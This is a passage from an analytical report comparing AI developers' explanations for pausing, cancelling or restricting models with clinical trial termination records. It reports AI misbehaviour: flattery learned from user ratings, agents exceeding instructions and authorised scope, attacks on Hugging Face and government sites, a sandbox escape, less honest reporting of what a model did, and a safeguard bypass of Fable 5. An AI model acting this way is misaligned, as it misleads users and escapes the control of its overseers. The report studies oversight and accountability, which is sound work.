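and training now favours flattery. In this example the switch comes when the ratings make up more than a third of the score. OpenAI published neither the real weights nor the real scores, so outsiders can follow the mechanism but can't check that it was the cause.

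OpenAI also described the evidence it had before the launch. Its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small share of users given the new version with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. OpenAI gave this result more weight than its expert testers' unease and launched the new version, a decision it later called wrong.

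The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model on the same kind of rating. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a test that measures approval. OpenAI wrote that the A/B tests lacked the right signals, but it did not explicitly mention this overlap.

The two posts agree about the training, but a reader of the first alone would think that OpenAI discovered the problem on the weekend after the launch. The second reveals that some of OpenAI's own testers had sensed something was off before the launch and that managers had overruled them. A form with a field for when the developer first noticed a problem would have revealed this in one line.

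The second post also contained promises that others could hold OpenAI to. The company said it would treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was based on impressions rather than measurements. It also said it would add a sycophancy test to its release process and announce even small updates, along with their known limitations. OpenAI did not publish test scores, say how many testers were involved or estimate how many people had acted on bad advice, and no outside group reviewed its account.

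### A pause that was over before outsiders heard of it

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped its own staff from using a model. According to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model was designed to work unaided for very long periods and had disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture that spring. OpenAI gave some employees monitored access, but paused it after seeing behaviour that its tests had missed. It restored limited access after building new tests and safeguards.

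In one example OpenAI gave, it had told the model to post its results from a public benchmark only on Slack, an internal chat service. The model instead followed the benchmark's own instructions and published them on the software site GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people working on the benchmark had already seen the method, and several later record-setting entries cited it. In a different task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions.

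These examples show the kind of fault in detail but give almost no indication of how common it was. OpenAI did not report how many sessions went wrong, when the pause began or how long it lasted, only that access had been back for several weeks. To test the new safeguards, it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. "Considerably more" could mean a rise from 10% to 40% or from 50% to 95%.

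Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in the newsletter thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing and for telling the public about it in detail. He also made a criticism that OpenAI could have avoided by publishing less. He thought the details showed that the model would get round its instructions whenever that helped it finish a task, which was a deeper problem than the remedies addressed.

OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards since restoring access to the model. On the day it published this statement, it discovered that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, Jeremy Kahn later reported in Fortune. The attack came from a separate set of security evaluations, so the statement about the restored model may have been true. But readers could easily have taken it as reassurance about OpenAI's models in general.

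The episode also fits poorly into the usual categories of pullback, because OpenAI stopped staff from using an unreleased model rather than from training it. News reports called the company's training pause in September its second pause and did not count this one. A law that covered only releases and training runs would not apply to this episode either.

### Several reasons for the August pause

OpenAI explained its first training pause in stages. Early in August, members of its technical staff told a security conference that the company was slowing its testing while it improved security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which OpenAI had concluded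 only the night before.

OpenAI took longer to disclose the pause itself. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) dates the start to late July, so the pause was over when OpenAI announced it. The company's largest planned run was still on hold.

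OpenAI gave two main reasons, the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra, and added that its research was moving fast. According to Fortune (2026), it told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct response to the Hugging Face incident in particular, although the incident had shown how urgent they were. Sam Altman, the chief executive, instead emphasized to the journalist Alex Heath that the unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", a remark quoted by thezvi. Heath's article for TIME, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), opens with a model's escape from its test environment.

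All of these can be true at once, but they should change a reader's beliefs in different ways. If the problem was weak security around the research computers, OpenAI could fix it and continue with the same models. If Astra was very good at hacking, the main danger was what people might do with it. Misalignment, when a model pursues something other than what its developers intend, is a fault in the model itself. OpenAI did say in its post that more evidence of alignment was needed before the largest run went ahead, but readers could learn only from Altman's interview that the models were already showing problems.

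The dates also raise a doubt about one of the reasons, Astra's hacking ability. This reason is the one most closely tied to a written rule. Fortune notes that OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, committed it to pausing development if a model reached the "Critical" threshold. But OpenAI reached its conclusion about the hacking ability on the night of 6 August, and if Kahn's dating is right, the pause had started a week or so earlier. Early test results may have influenced the decision, or the finding may explain only why the slowdown continued. The post doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

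The numbers in the post concern the remedy. Monitoring takes computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use, and OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors pick up suspicious activity. OpenAI also admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. The post gave no test results for Astra or any other model, but OpenAI promised a technical report on Hugging Face and later published one. OpenAI said outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate the report.

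Stating a reason also prompts rivals to say whether they have the same problem. Anthropic said its own safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The article also reported that every major AI laboratory had recently reported security incidents, which gave readers a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim.

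### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Newspapers varied in how much they reported about the reason. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour.

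Jain was more specific in an interview with the Wall Street Journal. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and that it did worse on what OpenAI calls scope authorization. The model would continue without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

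The reports even differed about what had happened to the model. Zeff wrote that OpenAI was "scrapping" the release, Beaumont wrote that it was "delaying" it, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the company had chosen not to release the model. On a trial registry, the sponsor would have had to pick one label, withdrawn or suspended. Zeff's version is probably the most accurate, since OpenAI told him it would focus on the safety of later, more capable models.

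OpenAI had good reasons to publicize this decision. The next day, its president was due at a White House meeting on AI and Altman was due to speak at the company's annual developer conference. The industry was also under pressure over agents that had broken into other people's systems, and cancelling a model for safety made OpenAI look careful. The stated reason could still be true, because a company that only wanted to look careful could have said just that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", and probably wouldn't have volunteered that it deceived users more than the old one.

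The cancellation is also consistent with OpenAI keeping a promise from its GPT-4o postmortem. In May 2025, it promised to treat deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. Almost seventeen months later it blocked one, citing deception as one of two reasons. Other pressures may have mattered more, but without the postmortem, readers would have no promise to compare the decision with.

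### Looking for the same faults in GPT-6.2 Astra

Because Jain named two faults, readers knew what to look for in the next model. They also had a baseline from the launch of the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI had built a test based on what it learned at Hugging Face. The test gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded how often they went beyond the targets they were allowed to touch. Without the released product's safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI's safety overview also described GPT-6 Astra as better at staying within its authorized scope.

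OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. They did better than GPT-6 Astra on one of the two points that had stopped GPT-6.1 and worse on the other.

| Fault named in September | GPT-6.1 Astra against GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 models against GPT-6 Astra |
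|---|---|---|
| Going beyond what the user authorized | Worse | Fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks |
| Not telling users what it did or didn't do | Worse | In two tests, more often failed to mention obstacles such as a missing file |

The problem with scope seems to have improved, at least in a related test, but part of the problem with honest reporting came back. OpenAI also said that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. That helps people who use Codex, but it doesn't fix the model itself, and people who use the model through other software may not get those instructions.

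Without Jain's interview, the missing-file result would have looked like a small flaw in a long list of tests. The interview lets readers see that GPT-6.2 still has some form of the fault that led OpenAI to cancel a release two months earlier. The fault may be milder or narrower in GPT-6.2, but the comparison with GPT-6 Astra can't settle whether it is milder. Astra is a sensible baseline, since Jain used it too, but only GPT-6.1's scores would show how bad the fault has to be before OpenAI holds a model back. If the cancellation had been attributed only to "strategic priorities", readers would have had no reason to ask how GPT-6.2 compares with GPT-6.1.

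### The pause of 20 September to 1 October

When OpenAI was deciding about GPT-6.1, it had already paused training of its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. On 20 September, an agent taking a test in searching for information sent questions to a public chatbot, although it should have had no internet access. OpenAI published a technical report on 25 September, and Kahn notes that this was the first such escape the company had disclosed since announcing its stronger safeguards in August.

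This explanation included a condition for restarting, which the August one had mostly lacked. OpenAI said it would resume when it had confirmed that the gap in its network controls was closed and had done more red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weak points. Such a condition is useful because outsiders can later ask whether the company met it, although here OpenAI itself decided whether it had. In November, OpenAI reported that frontier training now runs with no live connection to the internet, which at least matches the reason it had given.

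Newspaper readers could still come away with the wrong cause, because when a company announces a pause on the same day as two pieces of bad news, readers will link the pause to whichever they hear about first. Condon (2026) wrote in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. But if the pause began on 20 September, OpenAI had stopped training five days before that disclosure. An OpenAI employee also wrote that work on the most capable models "remains stopped", which suggests that the decision came well before the announcement.

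Transluce, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, said it had found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not answered Fortune's questions about this. If Transluce was right, the published reason was accurate but incomplete, because the test with the chatbot was only part of what went wrong that weekend.

During the pause, OpenAI also proposed a more demanding standard for restarting. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The company would then have to give reasons for continuing, not just for stopping. OpenAI called this an aim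 to build towards, and admitted that safety cases for AI would be hard to make as rigorous as those in other industries.

### Stopping for cost or strategy

Retiring an expensive model is the closest AI equivalent to ending a clinical trial for business reasons. In April 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 for developers, it said it would switch off GPT-4.5 Preview, a very large model that was costly to run, three months later. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 performed as well or better on many important tasks, at much lower cost and with less delay.

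This is a business reason, and it is much more informative than most registry entries of that kind. Customers could compare the two models' prices and run both on their own work for three months before OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5. If they found that GPT-4.5 was far better at something, they would know that OpenAI had withdrawn it to save money. OpenAI later gave an equally specific reason for retiring GPT-4o, low usage, but customers cannot check it because only OpenAI can count its users.

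Other decisions have both business and safety reasons. gentic.news' *OpenAI Shelves 'Adult Mode' Chatbot Indefinitely, Citing Safety Risks and Strategic Refocus* describes a planned feature that would have let OpenAI's chatbots write sexual material. The reported reasons included unhealthy emotional attachment to AI, the difficulty of training a model to write explicit text while keeping illegal material out, and a wider retreat from "side quests" that also ended the video generator Sora. The article relies on other reporting, so it is uncertain how much each reason mattered. If OpenAI had to state on a form whether findings had contributed, its answer would depend on whether it had test results showing that its filters failed or only expected problems.

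AI developers and drug sponsors may also be tempted to misrepresent their reasons in opposite ways. A drug company with disappointing results would like to cite business reasons, because a safety finding damages the product and perhaps every similar product it owns. In 2026, when Altman and other executives were publicly calling for a slowdown, an AI developer whose model was late or too expensive might have preferred to say it was being careful. GPT-6.1 doesn't look like such a case, since Zeff reported that it was better than its predecessors at long tasks and at writing. But "safety concerns" without further detail could become as hard to interpret as "business decision".

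### The cases side by side

| Case | Who decided | Reason given | Wait for the explanation | Data attached | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Microsoft | Users attacked an overlooked weakness | Within two days | None | Users had seen the fault |
| Galactica demo, 2022 | Meta | "Feedback", with no fault named | No cause given | None | Users had seen the fault |
| Gemini's pictures of people, 2024 | Google | Badly judged tuning, excessive caution | One day | None | Users had seen the fault |
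| GPT-4o rollback, 2025 | OpenAI | Reward signals, missing tests, a wrong decision to launch | Days for the first post, four days for the second | Timeline, no test scores | Users had seen the fault |
| GPT-4.5 Preview, 2025 | OpenAI | Newer model cheaper and about as good | None, with three months' notice | Prices | Customers could compare the two |
| Long-running model, 2026 | OpenAI | Unwanted actions that tests had missed | Weeks at least | Examples, no rates | None described |
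| Training pause, July to August 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face, Astra's hacking ability, misalignment | Around three weeks from the start | Cost of monitoring, no test scores | Advisers reviewed the Hugging Face report |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI | Less honest reporting, exceeding its scope | Announced with the decision | Direction of change, no scores reported | None described |
| Training pause, September 2026 | OpenAI | A gap in network controls | Five days | Technical report on the incident | Transluce had separate evidence |

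Every stop in the table was the developer's own decision. Governments have ordered other stops, as with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and in those cases both the government and the developer have something to explain.

Developers explained themselves fastest when users had already seen the fault, because by then they had little to gain from staying silent. The two stops that took weeks to become public both happened inside OpenAI, where nobody was waiting for an explanation. September's pause was also internal, but OpenAI explained it in five days. By then reporters, lawmakers and groups such as Transluce were looking for incidents, and the company may have expected somebody else to find this one. A public that knows what to watch for can apparently get explanations sooner, even without a law.

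Developers' statements were weakest on data. They described causes, gave examples and even admitted to bad decisions, but they seldom included a number that would let a reader judge how serious the fault was. By contrast, a terminated trial with posted results reports figures on side effects but may give only two words about why it stopped.

Four of the explanations involve gaps in OpenAI's tests or safeguards. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in 2025, its tests for the long-running model were designed for shorter tasks, its monitoring before August 2026 did not cover every run, and its network controls had a hole in September. GPT-6.1 Astra is the exception, because tests caught the fault before any customer encountered it. This pattern, which is clear only when the accounts are read together, is probably the most useful information in them for anyone deciding how far to trust OpenAI's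 next release.

Independent checking of such explanations may improve. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, announced that four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, were starting to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest and on what the assessors may publish and when. It began after all of the stops described here, so the assessors weren't in place for those but can test OpenAI's next explanation.

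### Pullbacks that leave no account

Publicly known cases are a biased sample. People remember Tay and the GPT-4o update because millions could see what had gone wrong, and the internal pauses are known only because OpenAI chose to describe them. Another developer that dropped three models this year and told nobody would not appear in the table, and might therefore look safer than OpenAI.

Published explanations can give a very distorted picture of why developers pull models, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose developers pull 100 models, 10 because of faults the public has seen and 90 for other reasons. They publish explanations for 9 of the 10 and 5 of the 90. Anyone collecting published explanations will find 14 cases, and 9 of them, or 64%, will involve a fault the public has seen, although the true share is 10%. Every case in the collection will also have an explanation, although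 developers published none for 86 of the 100 models.

*Automating Public Services*, a 2022 study by the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University, documented 61 automated systems that government bodies in several countries had paused or cancelled. Doubts about whether a system worked were a common reason, and court cases, protests and press investigations also contributed. The researchers could find these systems because public bodies keep records and usually have to answer questions about them. Private companies leave far fewer records when they cancel a model, so those cancellations are harder to count.

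*The Fall of an Algorithm*, a 2024 paper by Nari Johnson and colleagues, analysed 40 cases in which an organization abandoned an algorithm because of actual or possible harm. They found a common pattern in which someone discovered the harm, publicity and argument followed, and the organization decided to stop. This definition of abandonment suits their aim of understanding how campaigns against harmful systems succeed, but it excludes systems dropped for cost or strategy. Cases in which a company quietly found a harm and stopped would also be very hard to include.

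Neither study can therefore show what share of abandoned AI systems go unexplained, a figure the registry studies provide for trials. The number of unexplained AI pullbacks could be a handful or several hundred a year, and only the developers are in a position to know.

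## When a government orders the stop: Fable 5, Mythos 5 and clinical holds

When a government orders a stop, the company can report the order but may not know the full reason for it. Anthropic was in this position in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department restricted two of its models three days after launch. Drug sponsors can face the same problem when the FDA imposes a clinical hold, but written rules cover what the FDA must tell them.

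### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners for defensive work.

That Friday, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, said the letter contained no specific details of the security concern. Bloomberg reporters saw a copy of the letter, and their report, carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic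 warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), confirmed that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions.

The order did not cover American citizens. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone that day because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Anthropic published its reason for doing this, but the government did not publish a reason for the order.

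Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes as a private notice to one company that it needs a licence to export something. He cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, but his order also covered citizens of allied countries. He didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

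The stated reason, "national security", was about as informative as "business decision" is in a trial registry, because officials would have cited it whether Fable 5's safeguards had failed or a foreign power had gained access to Mythos 5.

### The government's reasons

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the clearest early account from the government's side in a post on X on 13 June, described in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. He said the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls "reluctantly" when Amodei refused. Sacks rejected Anthropic's view that the bypass was minor, saying it could let people operate what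 he called a cyberweapon. He presented this account as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, not as the Commerce Department's official explanation.

The partner was Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found the bypass and promptly told Anthropic. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, then mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

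Other officials and unnamed sources gave different reasons. One official said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this when the two discussed the bypass.

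The White House also said it had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos (Axios' *They screwed us* (2026)). Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 launched. If so, Amazon's finding may have settled an argument already under way.

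Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, later told a House hearing that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). When members of Congress asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He also said that the State, Defense and Energy departments have to approve ordinary licences but not this kind of letter.

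| Reason | Who gave it | What would have resolved it |
|---|---|---|
| A way around Fable 5's safeguards | Sacks | A better safeguard |
| Suspected Chinese access to Mythos | An unnamed source, reported by Albergotti | Tighter control over who has access |
| Government systems not yet secure enough | An unnamed official, to Axios | Time |
| Mythos in the hands of a suspect foreign organization | The White House, to Axios | An agreed list of users |
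| Risks of spreading the model | Kessler | Unclear |

These reasons can all be true, but the bypass alone doesn't explain the whole order. The bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards, while Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards and went only to partners Anthropic trusted. Worry about foreign access better explains the restriction on Mythos 5.

The way the government relaxed the order suggests that it had both concerns. On 26 June it let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, after evaluating "diversion risks" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026), the danger that a controlled technology will reach the wrong people. It kept the restrictions on Fable 5 until 30 June, by which time Anthropic had built a new filter to block the bypass.

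Meanwhile, outsiders had to guess the reason for the order. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) first linked it to Britain's AI Security Institute, whose testers had announced "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, one that would unlock a wide range of forbidden behaviour. It then gave the Amazon report as another possible cause.

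### What depends on Anthropic's word

Anthropic published its fuller account on 30 June, the day the government lifted the controls. The company was a party to the dispute and had recently filed to go public, so it had good reason to describe the fault as small. Lutnick's letters confirm that he imposed and later lifted the controls, and reporters confirmed Amazon's role. But Anthropic is the only source for three important claims: its test results on other models, the new filter's success rate, and CAISI's opinion of its safeguards.

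The tests support Anthropic's main argument, that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic named Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 among the less capable models that found the same software flaws. Outsiders would need Amazon's report to repeat those tests on the publicly available models, because they don't otherwise know what to ask the models to do.

Anthropic also wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This seems to conflict with Kessler's answer, which attributed the assessment behind the order to CAISI. CAISI may have admired the safeguards but thought the underlying model too dangerous to spread, or Anthropic may have left out some criticism. If CAISI published its assessment, readers could find out.

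One outside expert, Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, supported Anthropic after reading Amazon's report. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, and that the researchers had asked the sort of questions software defenders normally ask (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not a neutral choice, but she had at least seen the evidence.

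Anthropic's first statement, on 12 June, left out a significant detail. It said that the technique had identified a few minor, previously known flaws. On 30 June Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic may have thought this unimportant, since it says even its small Haiku 4.5 could do the same, but it was the part of Amazon's finding closest to an actual attack. The first statement also said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, without mentioning the progress that the British testers had announced three days earlier.

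The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on the Friday, gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and offered no details of the threat. An official said the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic knew something about the concern by the evening, because its statement describes the bypass and says officials had given it "verbal evidence". Its stronger complaint is that officials had not put the reason in writing.

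### What the FDA must tell a sponsor

Section 312.42 of the FDA's regulations, available in full on the government's eCFR website, sets out the agency's duties when it orders a clinical hold. Before imposing a hold, the agency must try to resolve the problem with the sponsor, unless patients face immediate and serious risk. It can issue the order by telephone or in writing, but must identify the affected trials and briefly explain the basis for the hold. It must also provide a written explanation as soon as possible, and no more than 30 days after the hold begins.

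The regulation requires little detail in that explanation. The FDA must give the basis for the hold but need not attach data. But it can impose a hold only on listed grounds. For an early trial, these include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, unqualified investigators, and too little information to judge the risks. For later trials, they also include a study design that clearly can't meet its objectives.

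FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives examples that are more useful to a sponsor than these broad grounds. One is a plan to dose all volunteers at once with a drug that may well cause a sudden, unpredictable reaction. A sponsor that receives this explanation knows it can change the plan to treat one volunteer at a time, with a wait before the next.

Once the sponsor has answered every problem in the hold letter and asked to restart, the FDA has 30 days to reply in writing. It must give its reasons for lifting or keeping the hold. The sponsor can't restart just because the agency misses the deadline. A sponsor that disagrees with the FDA's reasons can ask for reconsideration, meet senior officials and suggest that the agency consult outside experts. The FDA decides whether to invite them, so the appeal stays inside the agency.

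The public has much weaker rights. The section on holds doesn't require the FDA to publish anything, and the agency generally keeps trial files confidential. Participants can request a copy of any safety report about their own use of the drug, but the report may not explain why the FDA stopped the whole trial.

| | Clinical hold | Order of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion beforehand | Required unless patients face immediate and serious risk | Hours of talks according to an official, a 90-minute deadline according to an Anthropic source |
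| Reasons to the company | Brief basis in the order, then a written explanation | No basis in the letter, some evidence given orally |
| Deadline for written reasons | 30 days | None reported |
| Reply to a proposed fix | Written, with reasons, within 30 days | No deadline reported, controls lifted after 18 days |
| Appeal | Reconsideration within the FDA | A licence application, though another company, Legion Legaltech, went to court |
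| Reasons to the public | None required, and usually confidential | None required, but both sides gave their own accounts |

The FDA's rules would have given Anthropic a better explanation, but they wouldn't have guaranteed one to the public. Their main deadline would have been too late even for the company. The suspension of Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so the government could have lifted it before a written explanation was due. A similar rule for AI would need a deadline of a few days.

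### Why a duty on companies isn't enough

If Anthropic had been required to fill in a public form on 12 June, it would have had to name the government order and say whether findings about the model's safety had contributed to the decision. Anthropic hadn't made the decision, so it could only have reported what officials told it and added that it disagreed.

A drug sponsor has the same difficulty. It can truthfully enter "FDA clinical hold" as its reason for stopping a trial, but patients can't tell from that whether the FDA was worried about liver injuries or an incomplete document. The sponsor can add the FDA's reason in its own words, but it may be no more candid about a hold than companies have been about rejection letters, and confidentiality limits the FDA's ability to correct it.

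The agency that orders a stop should therefore file its own entry alongside the company's. It would give its main reason for the stop, say whether findings about the product contributed, and state what would end it. Officials could still give "national security" as the main reason, so the question about findings would have to be compulsory for them too.

Publishing the reasons might also keep companies willing to warn the government. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said the order could discourage AI companies from being open with officials about their models, according to *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026). A company that can see what kind of finding leads to a shutdown has less reason to fear that any report might cause one.

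### What officials could safely have said on 12 June

A government sometimes can't publish every detail of its security grounds, but that doesn't justify complete silence. If Sacks's account was right, the Commerce Department could have announced that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, that officials considered this serious because the underlying model was exceptionally capable, and that they would lift the order once government testers had approved a fix.

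This wouldn't have taught attackers how to use the bypass. Sacks published most of it himself the next day, and an official told Axios that no other model on the market matched Mythos. Anthropic had already gone further on the evening of the order, when it described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

It is harder to say whether officials should have disclosed the exact prompts. If Anthropic was right that other models could already do the same things without a bypass, publishing the prompts would have given attackers little. But if the government was right that Fable 5 was uniquely dangerous, officials had good reason to withhold the prompts until Anthropic had a fix, since the company planned to bring the model back.

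A suspicion about a China-linked group would have justified more secrecy, because publishing it could have revealed how the government found out or warned the group to hide its activity. Officials could still have said that some of their reasons were classified, so readers knew the bypass was only part of the explanation. They could also have told Anthropic more in private, unless they feared a leak or suspected someone at the company. Because "classified" could become another catch-all, a congressional committee or an inspector general would need to see the full reasons.

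Customers wanted to know whether anyone had obtained the data they entered during the model's three days in use. Nolan cites a member of Parliament who said British hospitals were among the users. If officials knew of no such breach, they could have said so on the first day without helping an attacker.

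## Whether stated reasons hold up when someone checks them

Researchers can count the vague registry entries by reading them, but to check whether a stated reason is true, they need evidence that doesn't depend on the company's word. For drugs, they have used enrolment figures, genetic data and the FDA's letters. For AI, the best example is an outside investigation of OpenAI's agents in August 2026.

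### Enrolment figures

*Trends and Predictors of Premature Termination of Cardiovascular Trials* compares sponsors' stated reasons for stopping trials with the number of people recruited. It covers 2,202 adult trials that were registered between 2000 and March 2025 and stopped early. The researchers used a language model to help sort the reasons into categories, and two researchers checked a random 2% sample by hand, with more than 98% agreement. They classed enrolment as low if it was under 80% of a trial's target.

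| Stated reason | Trials | Below 80% of target | 80% or more | Figures missing | Share below 80%, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low recruitment | 946 | 766 | 73 | 107 | 91% |
| Financial or administrative | 228 | 164 | 37 | 27 | 82% |
| Sponsor or business decision | 262 | 173 | 47 | 42 | 79% |
| Safety or ethics | 116 | 73 | 29 | 14 | 72% |
| Futility | 186 | 115 | 52 | 19 | 69% |
| Treatment already shown to work | 48 | 27 | 16 | 5 | 63% |
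| No clear reason | 181 | 92 | 15 | 74 | 86% |

The last column leaves out trials with missing figures, so its percentages are higher than the published ones.

Sponsors that blame recruitment are nearly always right that they recruited too few people. The stated reason may be true even in the 73 exceptions. Recruitment can take two difficult years to rise from 60% to 85% of the target before the sponsor gives up, and a trial that enrolled eight people against a target of ten counts as adequately recruited.

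But this is a weak test of why a trial stopped, because stopping early lowers enrolment whatever the reason. Suppose a trial plans to recruit 200 people over 20 months, and its sponsor stops it for safety after ten months, with 100 people enrolled. Recruitment was on schedule, but the 80% test counts enrolment as low. A trial with the same plan and only 40 people after ten months would have a real recruitment problem, and the test would put it in the same category. Comparing the pace of recruitment with the plan would be a better test.

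A shortfall is only weak evidence that a trial stopped because of poor recruitment. Of the trials that stopped because the treatment worked, 63% fell below 80%, though poor recruitment presumably didn't cause those stops. If a reader thinks it equally likely that a trial stopped for recruitment or for a reason like that, learning of a shortfall multiplies the odds of recruitment by 91/63, or about 1.4, which raises its probability from 50% to only 59%.

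The same problem affects the 173 trials that were stopped for stated business reasons and fell short of their enrolment targets. The sponsor may have had commercial reasons to end a trial that was going well, slow recruitment may have made the trial too expensive, or the sponsor may have seen disappointing results. The enrolment figure could be the same in each case, so it isn't enough to identify the motive.

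The review's abstract nevertheless concludes that sponsors often under-report poor recruitment, and states that 625 of the 1,571 trials with low enrolment did not report recruitment failure. That figure appears to be a mistake. It equals 1,571 minus all 946 trials whose sponsors cited poor recruitment, but only 766 of those trials had low enrolment. The correct number is 805, or just over half. Both counts include trials that stopped for safety or because the treatment worked, whose sponsors may have had no recruitment failure to report.

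The 47 trials stopped for business reasons after reaching 80% of their recruitment target deserve more attention because they were closer to producing an answer. Slow recruitment is a poor explanation for stopping them, since the sponsors had already found most of the participants. CONVINCE was a trial of this kind, with three years of follow-up when its sponsor stopped it, citing commercial reasons. The figures don't show that any of the 47 drugs had failed, but an investigator with limited time could sensibly start with these trials.

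Trials stopped without a clear reason are the hardest to check because their sponsors often leave out the evidence too. Enrolment figures were missing for 41% of these trials, compared with 16% of those where the sponsor cited business reasons and 11% where it cited recruitment.

### Genetic evidence and business stops

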